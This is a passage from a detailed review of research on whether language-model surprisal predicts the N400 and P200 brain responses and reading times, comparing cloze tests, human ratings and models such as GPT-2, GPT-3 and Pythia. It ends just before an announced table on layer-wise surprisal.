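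The N400 varied with GPT-2's probabilities even among the unexpected endings, which is evidence against the idea that context helps only with a few likely words. Surprisal was the better single predictor overall, but raw probability explained some variation that surprisal didn't, so the best description combined a logarithmic and a linear function of probability. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2024) reports that the linear part was significant for all words between 300 and 400 ms, but only for words with a cloze probability above 5% over the whole window from 300 to 500 ms.

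Szewczyk and Federmeier think the two parts have different causes. The linear part would come from predicting a specific word, and the logarithmic part from predicting features of its meaning, such as "animal" or "edible". Their explanation adapts a proof by Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy about reading times. Suppose that a word has k features, that the word's probability is the product of the features' probabilities, and that each feature adds to the N400 in a straight line. If all the features are equally probable, each has a probability of P^(1/k), and the total is

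k · (1 − P^(1/k))

As k grows, this approaches −ln P, which is surprisal in natural-log units. With one feature, a word with a probability of 0.01 gives 0.99 and a word with a probability of 0.0001 gives 1.00. With 100 features, the totals are 4.5 and 8.8. Many small linear effects therefore add up to a logarithmic one. This makes features a possible source of the logarithm, but Szewczyk and Federmeier have no direct evidence linking either part of the curve to its proposed cause.

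Other comparisons also favor the logarithm over raw probability. Yan and Jaeger (2019), in *Early context effects on event related potentials over natural inputs*, reanalyzed responses to about 700 content words from English novels. Using a model that combined several kinds of word counts, they found that surprisal predicted the N400 better than raw probability did. The workshop paper *The more human-like the language model* compared 43 transformers and found that the better a model's predictions fitted the N400, the greater the advantage of surprisal over raw probability. The two models that fitted best, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, each have about six billion parameters, and surprisal outperformed raw probability for both. The paper takes this as support for the logarithmic account because it considers models closer to human knowledge of language a better guide to how the N400 depends on probability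 in people. This assumes that a model with a better fit to the N400 has probabilities closer to a reader's, which is disputed.

Michaelov and Bergen then tested a wider range of curves on six N400 datasets, including the five that Szewczyk and Federmeier had used. They calculated surprisal with 37 transformers and raised it to powers between 0.1 and 2, where a power of 1 is ordinary surprisal. With a power above 1, the N400 grows faster and faster as words become more surprising, as some studies have found for reading times, and with a power below 1 its growth slows down. The best single predictor overall was surprisal raised to a power below 1, which they call sub-logarithmic. For almost all models and datasets, it explained everything that the linear and logarithmic functions had explained together.

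A fall in probability from 0.30 to 0.003 and then to 0.00003 shows why a single curve, such as the square root of surprisal, can replace the mixture. The two steps are equal in surprisal, but the second is tiny in raw probability. In the square root of surprisal (measured in bits), the steps are about 1.6 and 1.0. As a function of probability, this curve lies between a straight line and a logarithm, as does a mixture of the two.

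Michaelov and Bergen point out that no existing theory predicted a sub-logarithmic curve. The curve may come from the brain, for example if the N400 has a maximum size and very surprising words come close to it. It could also come from the language models. If their probabilities are further from human expectations for very unlikely words than for likely ones, extra bits of surprisal at the top of the scale will be less predictive of the N400, and the curve will flatten there. In either case, the strict version of surprisal theory, in which a word's effect is exactly proportional to its surprisal, doesn't quite hold for the N400. Surprisal is still a much better approximation than raw probability for the unlikely words that cloze tests cannot measure.

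### Language models against people's guesses

For decades, researchers measured how predictable a word was by asking people to guess it. If a language model's surprisal predicts the N400 better than those guesses do, the model might seem to be the better account of what readers expect.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet So Far*, designed their comparison to favor human predictions over those of language models. They used data from an experiment that nine British laboratories ran with 334 participants, in which the predictability of a noun varied from sentence to sentence. Thirty people had supplied guesses for each sentence. The researchers removed every noun that nobody had guessed, because cloze, unlike a language model, cannot distinguish between such words. This left 14,456 trials from the part of the data they analyzed. They also converted the cloze probabilities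 to surprisal, which predicted the N400 better than raw cloze did (the AIC was 4.3 lower).

They then compared cloze surprisal with surprisal from eight language models. Three models did better than cloze, with AICs lower by 7.8 (GPT-3), 4.1 (ALBERT) and 2.0 (RoBERTa). The other five, including GPT-2, did worse, and surprisal from BERT had no significant effect. Adding GPT-3's surprisal to a regression with cloze improved the fit (χ² = 9.6, p = 0.015), but adding cloze to a regression with GPT-3's surprisal did not (χ² = 1.7, p = 0.87).

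GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 only slightly better than cloze surprisal. It improved a regression without any measure of predictability by a χ² of 39.6, compared with 31.7 for cloze. Cloze surprisal came from the guesses of only 30 people, yet it predicted the N400 better than most language models of the time. In a later experiment, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues found that GPT-3's surprisal also predicted the N400 better than cloze, plausibility ratings and a measure of semantic similarity.

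More recent models have widened the gap with cloze. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing*, combined eight English datasets with 492 participants and 58,353 responses to nouns. Six of the datasets, with about three quarters of the responses, had cloze scores. Surprisal from two recent open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, explained much variation beyond cloze (χ² = 374 and 381). Also giving the models all the sentences that participants had read before the target sentence added a little more (χ² = 21 and 32). This makes sense if readers carry expectations from one sentence to the next, though it also means that many studies have given their models less context than their participants had.

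De Varda and colleagues found a different best predictor of the N400. For each word in Frank's 205 sentences, they collected cloze guesses from about 80 people. About 60 other people saw the sentence up to and including that word and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would expect the word. The instructions stressed that the rating was for expectation, not for whether the word made sense. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood from adding each measure to a regression that predicted the N400 from word length, frequency and position. The χ² is twice the gain.

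| Measure of predictability | Gain in log-likelihood for the N400 |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | 35.4 |
| GPT-2 surprisal, largest version | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 surprisal, smallest version | 24.3 |
| Cloze surprisal | 20.8 |
| Cloze probability | 18.7 |
| Four-word n-gram surprisal | 14.8 |
| Recurrent network surprisal | 12.9 |
| Phrase-structure grammar surprisal | 12.2 |

Ratings were also the best predictor of the LAN, one of the two left-front components, and roughly tied with two of the larger transformers for the P600. The measures ranked in the same order for the N400 when de Varda and colleagues fitted the regressions on four fifths of the words and tested them on the rest.

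### Why guesses and ratings differ

The two studies seem to conflict. Human judgments predicted the N400 less well than GPT-3 in the first study but better than every model in the second, while GPT-2 did worse than cloze in the first and better in the second. This is partly because cloze, which is based on people's guesses, is a cruder measure than ratings.

Cloze gives a score of zero to every word that nobody supplies, and small groups miss many reasonable words. If one person in a hundred would supply a word, a group of 30 has a 74% chance of missing it, and a group of 80 has a 45% chance.

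The N400 can differ between words that both have a cloze probability of zero. Michaelov and colleagues give an example from Ito and colleagues about Jack, who studied medicine and now works as a "doctor". Nobody supplied "patient" or "tenant", and raters found them equally implausible, yet "patient" produced a smaller N400. Surprisal from two older recurrent networks predicted this difference. The difference might come from prediction or from the association between "patient" and "medicine".

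Researchers can't take the logarithm of a cloze probability of zero, so they have to replace the zeros with something. De Varda and colleagues used a standard correction:

P = (number of people who supplied the word + 1) / (N + K)

A word that nobody supplied gets a probability of 1/(N + K), where N is the number of responses and K is the number of different words among them. If 80 responses to a sentence with one obvious continuation contain only 5 different words, any unsupplied word gets 1/85, or 1.2%. If 80 responses to an open-ended sentence contain 60 different words, an unsupplied word gets 1/140, or 0.7%. An absurd word in the first sentence therefore counts as more probable than a reasonable but unsupplied word in the second. GPT-2 avoids this problem because it calculates a separate probability for each word.

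This helps explain why GPT-2 beat cloze in Frank's sentences, which came from novels and contained many words that few people would guess. Michaelov and colleagues removed the unguessed nouns, and cloze beat GPT-2 in their data. But removing those nouns doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the unlikely words that remain have inflated cloze probabilities. If one person in a hundred would supply a word and one of the 30 people asked happens to guess it, its cloze probability is recorded as 3.3%, more than three times too high.

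Ratings avoid most of this, because a person can rate any word, including one they would never have thought of, and the average of 60 ratings can take many values. They may also have an advantage that has less to do with prediction, because raters see the word before judging it and can notice how well it fits. If the N400 partly reflects the effort of fitting a word into its sentence, ratings would capture some of that too and predict the N400 better than a pure measure of expectation. But ratings are slow, conscious judgments, unlike whatever happens in the first 400 ms. It is also unclear whether they would predict the N400 better than a stronger model would, because the largest model de Varda and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's roughly 173 billion.

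Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested why language model surprisal outperforms cloze. They used reading times rather than EEG, so their results bear on the N400 only indirectly. Using the smallest GPT-2 model and four English reading datasets, they first confirmed that GPT-2 surprisal predicted eye movements better than cloze surprisal did. They then degraded GPT-2's probabilities in three ways, each imitating a possible weakness of cloze.

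To imitate a small group of people, the researchers drew as many random words from GPT-2 as there had been human responses and calculated probabilities from the counts. To remove fine distinctions of meaning, they grouped similar tokens and gave every word in a group the group's total probability, so "couch" and "sofa" could count as the same word. To imitate people's reluctance to supply rare words, they let GPT-2 give proper probabilities only to common tokens.

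Each change made the fit to reading times significantly worse. With the random draws, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than cloze did. Much of the model's advantage in the original comparison therefore came from the finer resolution of its probabilities. GPT-2 calculates its probabilities exactly, while cloze probabilities have to be estimated from a few dozen answers. A cloze test with many more participants might remove much of this advantage, although Nair and Oh point out that participants would still be producing a word without time pressure, not understanding one.

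They also warn that GPT-2's fine distinctions could help it predict reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction. A reader's expectations may or may not distinguish between "couch" and "sofa", and a good fit to reading times isn't enough to tell. The same caution applies to the N400. GPT-3's better fit than cloze shows that 30 guesses are a coarse measure of what readers expect, but not that GPT-3's expectations are closer to a reader's than another person's are.

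### Predictable words in speech

All the studies above measured the N400 in a fixed window, usually from 300 to 500 ms after a word appeared on a screen. If surprisal affects the timing of the response as well as its size, a fixed window will miss part of the effect. Speech is useful for testing this because audiobooks contain thousands of words spoken at a natural pace.

The flexible temporal response function (TRF) with which Dou and colleagues found earlier and smaller peaks for predictable words lets the response to each word i vary in three ways:

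rᵢ(t) = aᵢ · h(cᵢ · (t − tᵢ − bᵢ))

Here h is the fixed waveform of an ordinary TRF, tᵢ is the word's start time, aᵢ scales the response, bᵢ moves it earlier or later, and cᵢ stretches or compresses it. A small neural network calculated aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ from the surprisal of the current word and the word before it. Changing the response's size and timing improved the prediction of new EEG recordings, but changing its duration did not. Predictable words therefore seem to produce earlier responses rather than shorter ones.

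The 19 listeners had heard 11,419 words of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The researchers repeated the analysis on recordings from 33 other people who heard two audiobooks at once, one in each ear, and attended to only one. The flexible TRF again predicted the EEG better than the fixed one for the attended story, but not for the ignored one. If the improvement had come from the sound of the words, it should have appeared for both stories. However, responses to ignored speech are so weak that the method might have missed an effect there.

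A surprising word produced a later and larger response, but a surprising word before it made that response earlier and smaller. Listeners may adapt when speech becomes hard to predict. The flexible TRF outperformed the fixed one only when the network received the previous word's surprisal as well as the current word's. This might explain why earlier studies missed the change in timing, since most measured the predictability of a single target word in each sentence.

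The delay might also arise because surprising words take longer to identify in speech. A listener can't identify a word until enough of it has been spoken, and surprising words tend to be longer. Dou and colleagues calculated each word's uniqueness point, the moment at which its sounds distinguish it from every other word. The uniqueness point had a correlation of about 0.5 with surprisal. But when they used it in place of surprisal, the flexible TRF did worse than the fixed one, and adding surprisal to the uniqueness point improved predictions. Later identification therefore doesn't fully explain the delay.

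This finding conflicts with a near consensus that the timing of the N400 is very stable within a person. Dou and colleagues suggest that the shifts are too small to see in an average of a few dozen trials, and they describe the gain in prediction from modeling them as very modest. A regression that assumes a fixed latency therefore still captures most of what surprisal can predict about the N400. Its main drawback is that researchers can mistake an early response for a weak one if they measure only the average in a fixed window. There are also reasons to wait for a replication. The analysis used the same timing rule for every listener and electrode, so it can't show how many individuals have the effect. In the recordings with two audiobooks, the improvement appeared only when the network received the surprisal of exactly two words, the current one and the previous one.

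## Does the P200 respond to surprising words?

Some experiments have found that unexpected words produce a smaller P200 than expected words, some a larger one, and some no difference. Researchers agree that unexpected words make the N400 larger, so they can test how well a language model's surprisal predicts that increase. They don't yet know what surprisal should predict for the P200.

### What the P200 reflects

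In reading, the P200 follows a small negative wave called the N1. Nieuwland (2019) reviewed early responses to predictable words in *Do 'early' brain responses reveal word form prediction during language comprehension?* and reported that the P200 changes when people see the same thing again. Many researchers therefore think it reflects "perceptual matching", in which the brain compares what the eyes see with patterns in memory. For a written word, these patterns would include its letters and overall shape. Consistent with this, Yan and Jaeger found that voltages at about 100, 150 and 200 ms varied with features of a word's form, such as its length and the number of other words that look like it.

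Expectation could still affect the P200. A reader who expects "paint" may be ready for the look of the word as well as its meaning, and so may recognize it sooner. The P200 might then grow because the word matched the expectation, or shrink because the word took less work to recognize.

Listening adds another difficulty, because the start of almost any sound, even a click, also produces an N1 and a P200. The loudness of speech changes constantly, so an audiobook produces a stream of these responses, which overlap with any effect of predictability. Speakers also tend to pronounce unpredictable words more slowly and clearly, so a larger P200 to a surprising word could be a response to how the speaker said it.

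Surprisal also seems to change the brain's response to the sound itself. *Quantifying the Influence of Lexical Surprisal on Acoustic Speech Encoding* reports that the EEG followed the loudness of less predictable words more closely, even after controlling for pitch and other features of the speaker's pronunciation. In *Earlier sensory encoding for surprising words in connected speech*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Synigal and colleagues (2026) fitted separate temporal response functions (TRFs) to words with low and high surprisal. The response to loudness came sooner for surprising words, both in 19 listeners and in another 21. The researchers had expected it to come sooner for predictable words, as Dou and colleagues had found for the N400-like response. They have not yet ruled out an effect of attention.

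Neither study measured the P200 separately, but their results suggest that this is harder to do in speech. An ordinary TRF fits the same response to loudness for every word. If surprisal changes the shape of that response, some of the change will appear in the estimated response to surprisal, and part of it may fall at around 200 ms. Most of the evidence on the P200 and predictability comes from reading, which avoids this problem.

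### Conflicting results in reading

Lee, Liu and Tsai (2012), in *The Time Course of Contextual Effects on Visual Word Recognition*, ran their experiment in Chinese because most Chinese words have two or three characters. In English, rare words tend to be longer than common ones, and length affects early responses. The researchers put each of 100 two-character words in two sentences. One sentence made the word easy to guess, with a cloze probability of about 0.8, and the other made it sensible but hard to guess, with a cloze probability below 0.1. Half the words were common and half were rare. Twenty-one people read each word in one of its sentences, then came back at least two weeks later and read it in the other.

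In the first session, unpredictable words produced a smaller P200 between 200 and 250 ms. Lee and colleagues suggest that these words need more attention, which reduces the P200, and that context helps readers recognize a word's form. The statistical evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Across the nine electrodes they analyzed, the overall effect of predictability was not significant (p = 0.18). The effect did vary between electrodes, and follow-up tests gave p < 0.001 at six of the nine. But those tests had 160 degrees of freedom, while a comparison across 21 readers would have 20, so they took little account of how much the overall effect varied between readers.

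The second session gave a different result. The table shows the voltage for unpredictable words minus the voltage for predictable words at electrode Cz, calculated from the averages that Lee and colleagues report. A negative number in the P200 column means that unpredictable words had a smaller P200.

| Words | N1 (120–150 ms) | P200 (200–250 ms) | N400 (300–500 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first session | −0.65 µV | −0.76 µV | −1.12 µV |
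| Rare, first session | +0.12 µV | −0.83 µV | −2.17 µV |
| Common, second session | −0.87 µV | −0.59 µV | −0.19 µV |
| Rare, second session | +0.08 µV | +1.20 µV | −0.61 µV |

For rare words, the P200 effect changed direction between the sessions. Lee and colleagues based their conclusion on the first session alone, because the effects of predictability and frequency had changed with repetition. That change was only just significant, so the reversal may be due to repetition or to chance.

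Nieuwland suggests a simpler explanation for the first session. The N400 can begin as early as 200 ms after a written word, and its first part makes the voltage more negative while the P200 is still under way. The apparently smaller P200 may therefore be the start of a larger N400. The results for rare words fit this explanation well, because the difference grew from almost nothing to −0.83 µV and then to −2.17 µV. The results for common words fit less well, because the difference was already −0.65 µV between 120 and 150 ms, which is probably too early for an N400. Responses to the preceding words might explain that early difference, because the two sentences for each target word had different wording before it.

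The design also can't separate a word's predictability from its sentence's constraint, which is how strongly the sentence leads people to expect one particular word. Sentences with predictable target words are always strongly constraining, while those with unpredictable targets may not be. Federmeier, Mai and Kutas (2005) and Wlotko and Federmeier (2007) studied constraint directly. According to Lee and colleagues, these studies found that strongly constraining sentences produced a larger P200 whether or not the expected word appeared. The effect occurred mainly when the word was in the right half of the visual field, which sends its signals to the left half of the brain first.

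If constraint is what matters, surprisal is the wrong number to compare with the P200. Entropy would be a better choice, because it measures how uncertain a model is before the word appears:

H = −Σ P(w) · log₂ P(w)

The sum is over every word w that could come next. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.90 and ten others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.8 bits. If it gives a thousand words the same probability, the entropy is about 10 bits. After "The bill was due at the end of the", the entropy is the same whether the next word is "month" or "hour", so the P200 should be the same too, although "hour" has a much higher surprisal.

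Entropy and surprisal tend to rise together in ordinary text, because surprising words mostly appear where many continuations are possible. Surprising words could therefore have smaller P200s on average even if the P200 depended only on the preceding context.

*When prediction is fulfilled* (Lai and Huettig, 2016) reports a larger P200 for expected words than for unexpected ones, but only when the words were emotionally neutral, such as "tower". The study recorded EEG from 28 Dutch readers and created unexpected words by swapping the target words of two sentences. Readers saw, for example, that Rapunzel was in a high "tower" or in a high "chocolate". Emotional words, which included "chocolate", produced about the same P200 whether or not they were expected. These results don't fit an explanation based on constraint alone, because the same strongly constraining sentences appeared in both conditions.

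Lai and Huettig suggest that confirmed predictions and emotional words both attract attention quickly or produce a small feeling of reward. An early N400 is another possibility, since the unexpected words made no sense in their sentences, but it would not easily explain why emotional words showed no difference.

A 2006 German study by Dambacher, Kliegl and colleagues initially found the opposite effect, a larger P200 for unpredictable words. Its 48 participants read whole sentences, and the researchers analyzed words in many positions. The P200 was larger at the start and end of sentences than in the middle, and words near the start are hard to predict because there is little context. Predictability and position were correlated at 0.41, so an effect of position could look like an effect of predictability. Lee and colleagues report that when Dambacher's team put both into one regression, predictability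 no longer affected the P200.

These studies also defined the P200 differently, as the average voltage from 140 to 200 ms in the German study and from 200 to 250 ms in Lee and colleagues' study. An early N400 would affect the later window much more, which may be one reason why only Lee and colleagues found a smaller P200 for unpredictable words.

### The P200 in ordinary sentences

The sentences in all these experiments were written for research. Frank and colleagues published recordings in 2015 that use sentences from novels, but the six components they reported do not include the P200. Comparisons that rely on those components, such as de Varda and colleagues' ranking of cloze, ratings and language models, therefore give no result for the P200. Getting one requires going back to the EEG and choosing a time window and a set of electrodes, and different choices can give different results.

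In the same study that compared surprisal with raw probability, Yan and Jaeger fitted a separate regression to the EEG every 4 ms at three electrodes along the midline of the head. The regressions controlled for word frequency, position in the sentence and eleven properties of the word's form, compressed into three numbers.

Surprising words produced a more positive voltage at around 200 ms. This is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found in their first session and of what an early N400 would produce.

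The early effect was weak. Yan and Jaeger ran 200 regressions per electrode, about ten of which would be significant by chance. To keep one chance fluctuation from being counted many times, they predicted each EEG sample from the 120 ms before it and analyzed only the part they could not predict. The effect remained significant after this correction, but not after the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and here required p < 0.00025.

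Yan and Jaeger also averaged the voltage from 140 to 200 ms, the window the German study had used. Surprisal had only a marginally significant effect there (χ² = 3.06, p = 0.08), and the semantic distance between a word and its context had no significant effect (χ² = 0.50). In the same recordings, the effect of surprisal on the N400 had a χ² of 8.92. Adding surprisal therefore improved the AIC by about 1 for the P200 and about 7 for the N400. Yan and Jaeger describe their results as some support for early effects of context and call for tests on other data.

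Filtering can also create a positive effect just before the N400. Researchers often remove slow drifts from the recording with a high-pass filter. Many of these filters run over the data forwards and backwards, so they can spread a distortion to earlier times. Nieuwland reproduces a demonstration in which filters with a cutoff of up to 1 Hz made a real N400 effect smaller and added an artificial positive effect before it, at about the time of the P200. Yan and Jaeger found a positive effect at 200 ms and a negative one later, which is the pattern this distortion would produce. Whether filtering caused their result depends on the settings used for the original recordings.

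### Nieuwland's case against early effects

Researchers have used early brain responses to support two hypotheses about prediction. The sensory hypothesis is that readers and listeners predict what a word will look or sound like, and that these predictions reach the parts of the brain that first process sights and sounds. The word recognition hypothesis is that prediction helps people identify a word before they relate its meaning to the sentence. The P200 results bear mainly on the word recognition hypothesis. Nieuwland reviewed eight kinds of early effect and judged the evidence for both hypotheses to be "weak and inconsistent", mostly because other researchers had either not tried to replicate the findings or had failed to do so.

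The earliest effect in the review comes from Dambacher, Rolfs and colleagues (2009), in *Event-Related Potentials Reveal Rapid Verification of Predicted Visual Input*. Their 32 participants read sentences such as "In his right hand, he held a ship of considerable length", with either "ship" or "scepter" as the target word. The preceding sentence described either a man with models of Columbus's fleet or a man on a throne with a golden crown, so each word was predictable in one story and unpredictable in the other. The voltages for predictable and unpredictable words differed between 50 and 90 ms after the word appeared. In 2012, the same group published two more experiments with the same materials, and neither showed the early effect.

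Presentation speed may explain the difference. In 2009, a new word appeared every 280 ms, and in the later experiments every 490 or 700 ms. At the faster rate, 50 to 90 ms after the target word appears is also 330 to 370 ms after the preceding word appeared, when that word's N400 is near its peak. The preceding word was the same in every version, but it may have fitted one story better than the other. Dambacher and colleagues found no differences in the response to the preceding word, but they checked only the first 280 ms of it.

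Nieuwland also criticizes the statistics of the 2009 study, which tested about 9,000 combinations of electrode and time point and counted an effect as real if it lasted more than 10 ms. Neighboring EEG samples are so similar that chance fluctuations can easily last that long.

In a 2012 experiment by Kim and Lai, readers who expected "cake" but saw "ceke" showed a larger positive wave at about 130 ms. Kim's laboratory did not find the same pattern in a replication, and neither did another group in two later experiments. Three quarters of the sentences in the original study contained a made-up word or a string of consonants, so readers may have paid unusual attention to spelling.

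Several studies of speech reported a negative wave at about 200 to 350 ms, the N200, when the first sound of a word differed from that of the expected word. Nieuwland argues that these studies defined the wave differently and that most or all of the effect could be an early N400, which can start 150 to 200 ms after a spoken word begins. Other studies that should have found a separate N200 did not.

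Nieuwland doesn't dispute that people predict during reading and listening, and accepts that some of the same criticisms apply to Nieuwland's own work. A lack of replications doesn't show that an effect is absent, especially since early effects are likely to be small and short. But without replications, no early effect in Nieuwland's review, including the one on the P200, has support comparable to that for the N400.

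### Ranking language models by the P200

A score that measures how well surprisal predicts the P200 doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. If a model's surprisal improved the fit by the same amount in two datasets, but with a weight of +0.2 µV in one and −0.2 µV in the other, the scores would look like a successful replication even though the results contradict each other. For the N400, researchers can reject effects in the wrong direction, as Frank and colleagues did. A useless predictor passes the usual χ² threshold of 3.84 in about 5% of tests, but in the expected direction in only about 2.5%. Researchers can't make this check for the P200 without an agreed direction.

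The effect is also too small to rank models reliably. In the sentences from novels, adding surprisal only marginally improved the fit to the P200. Good language models usually differ from each other by even less, so noise could easily determine their order.

A language model's hidden states would probably fit the P200 better than surprisal does, but this would not show that the P200 responds to surprising words. The P200 varies with the form of a word, so the fit could be better because hidden states contain information about word length.

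A stronger language model might still reveal a clearer effect. Yan and Jaeger calculated surprisal from counts of short word sequences, and de Varda and colleagues used transformers to find a P600 effect that older models had missed in the same recordings. Researchers could also test this on *DERCo*, a public dataset of EEG recorded during reading, whose averaged responses show a visible P200. On current evidence, the P200 can't be used to rank language models. If several datasets showed an effect in the same direction after controls for word form, position and the preceding word, researchers would know what to expect of a good model.

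## Do better language models fit the N400 better?

We might be able to rank language models by how well their surprisal predicts the N400, but we can't do so with the P200. In most comparisons, models that predict text better also have surprisal values that fit the N400 better. This does not hold for reading times, and one EEG study of people reading fairy tales also found no steady improvement in fit.

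A better language model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in a text. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so lower is better. A model with an average surprisal of 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words at each step. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) tested more than two dozen models and found that those with lower perplexity generally predicted reading times better. Frank and colleagues had reported much the same for the N400.

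### The Pythia models

Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, tested whether this still holds for much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The developers saved copies of each model throughout training, from before it had seen any text to after 300 billion tokens. Michaelov and Bergen used surprisal from these copies to predict the N400 in nine published studies and reading times in four published datasets, then tested how the AIC of the regressions changed with model size and amount of training.

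The results changed after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the full training.

| Stage of training | Effect on the fit to reading times | Effect on the fit to the N400 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion tokens, more training | Better (χ² = 10.21, p = 0.030) | None, the fit stays poor |
| After 2 billion tokens, more training | Worse (χ² = 10.19, p = 0.030) | Better (χ² = 24.02, p = 0.0001) |
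| After 2 billion tokens, larger model | Worse (χ² = 11.20, p = 0.025) | Better (χ² = 24.31, p < 0.0001) |

For the N400, extra training also helped larger models more than smaller ones (χ² = 8.87, p = 0.044). A χ² of 10.21 would normally give p ≈ 0.001, so the researchers presumably corrected for multiple tests. These values indicate how reliably the fit changes with size and training, but not by how much, and the change may be small. In de Varda and colleagues' ranking, the largest GPT-2 predicted the N400 only slightly better than the smallest, despite having about twelve times as many parameters.

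Michaelov and Bergen explain the difference by what the models learn at each stage. On standard tests of language ability, the saved copies from the first 2 billion tokens of training improved most at simple next-word prediction, and later copies increasingly improved at producing text that makes sense as a whole. Reading times may therefore depend on surface statistics, such as which words often occur together, and the N400 more on meaning.

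But the reading times and the N400s came from different kinds of text, which weakens the comparison. The reading times came from ordinary passages, such as newspaper editorials and stories, while the N400 studies measured responses to chosen words in sentences written for experiments. These sentences often differ in ways that a model can't detect from only the word or two before the chosen word. For example, "The bill was due at the end of the" can end in "month" or "hour". "The month" and "the hour" are both common, so a model that has learned little beyond pairs of words will give the two endings similar surprisals and can't predict the difference in the N400.

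This could explain why the fit to the N400 stayed poor during the first 2 billion tokens. In Frank and colleagues' sentences from novels, surprisal from four-word n-grams improved the fit to the N400 more than half as much as surprisal from the best GPT-2 model did. So surface statistics predict the N400 if they vary in the text. The later improvement is harder to attribute to the choice of sentences alone, because if the N400 depends on context, a model that can use more of that context should predict it better.

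### Why better models fit reading times worse

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the newest models predict text much better than people can. One of their examples is the word "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". If a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 4,096 and a large model gives it 1 in 2, the surprisals are 12 bits and 1 bit. Many readers don't know where Presley was born, so the word slows them down, and the small model predicts this slowdown better even though it predicts the text worse.

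Oh and Linzen attribute the gap partly to the amount of training text. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while models such as Llama 3 train on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also retain facts and phrases that people forget. In one regression analysis Oh and Linzen cite, models gave proper names much lower surprisals than people's reading times would suggest, and the mismatch was greater for larger models.

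The other part of their explanation is memory for the text itself. A transformer can use any earlier word in its input, even thousands of words back, and its access doesn't fade over time. When a passage appears twice, models give probabilities close to 1 to the words of the second copy. People are much worse at predicting those words, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Several studies have found that surprisal fits reading times better when researchers limit a model's access to earlier words.

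Oh and Linzen propose training models on amounts of text closer to a person's experience, and using recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the text in a fixed size. The change of architecture probably would not be enough, since *Revenge of the Fallen* (2024) found that recent recurrent models only match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. Oh and Linzen also call the evidence for their memory hypothesis observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody varied what readers knew or had to remember.

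Nearly all of that evidence concerns reading times. If unusually good prediction harmed the fit to every measure, Pythia's fit to the N400 should also have become worse with size and training, but it didn't. This may be because predicting a short sentence about a bill or a cup of tea requires no unusual facts and no memory of earlier pages. If so, larger and more fully trained models might fit the N400 worse when people read a long novel with many characters.

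Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a different explanation, that reading times depend mostly on the statistics of very short word sequences. They counted sequences in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared the resulting surprisals with the reading times of 470 people for 2,449 words. Surprisal based on single words (frequency) or on pairs of words correlated most strongly with reading times, and each additional word of context lowered the correlation.

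They then calculated how closely the surprisal of each saved copy of Pythia correlated with surprisal from word pairs and with reading times. Both correlations rose early in training, peaked at around 2 billion tokens and then fell. Across the copies, the two correlations were themselves correlated at 0.993 when reading time was measured as the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The pattern held in two other model families and in a second dataset, where 14 people read a whole novel.

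The correlation of 0.993 isn't decisive, because any other property of the models that peaked at the same point in training would produce a similar value. The best neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than the raw counts did, so short sequences don't explain everything. Michaelov and Levy suggest that neural models may estimate rare sequences better or capture another influence on eye movements, such as how closely neighboring words are related in meaning.

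Michaelov and Levy's argument from timing is more useful for comparing reading times with the N400. Readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and the eyes need 110 to 150 ms to prepare each movement. They calculate that the eyes begin preparing to leave an average word no more than 450 ms after first landing on the previous word, while the brain is still producing the N400 to that previous word. Predictions that affect how long the eyes stay must therefore often rest on an incomplete understanding of the sentence, and may be based on only the last word or two. The N400 develops later, so it can reflect more of the context.

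This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversal also appears in self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word and can wait as long as they like. Michaelov and Levy present short sequences as one of several influences on reading times.

Better models don't always fit reading times worse, either. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tested models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on eye movements in Chinese, using checkpoints from late in their training. When the measure was how long readers' eyes first rested on a word, the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal rose in one corpus from 194 with the smallest model to 676 with the largest. In another comparison, the gain peaked at 508 with a model of 160 million parameters and then fell to 396. The reversal may depend on the language, the text and the measure, and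 the largest of these models is fairly small.

### Predictions from inside a model

All these comparisons take probabilities from a model's final output. A transformer calculates that output in a series of layers, each of which revises the hidden state it receives from the layer before. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated surprisal from the layers in between as well, with a method called the logit lens. The method takes a hidden state h from the middle of the model and applies the step that normally turns the last hidden state into probabilities:

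P = softmax(LayerNorm(h) · W)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers in h, W converts them into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Early layers may represent information in a different format from the last one, so a variant called the tuned lens first applies a correction to h. Researchers train a separate correction for each layer to make its probabilities match the final ones as closely as possible. Neither method is trained on human data.

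Kuribayashi and colleagues used 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. One of their sources, Frank and colleagues' collection of sentences, has self-paced reading times, eye movements and N400 recordings, which allows a comparison that the Pythia study didn't. The table shows how much surprisal from each part of the model, computed with the tuned lens, improved the prediction of each measure. The values are gains in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models.

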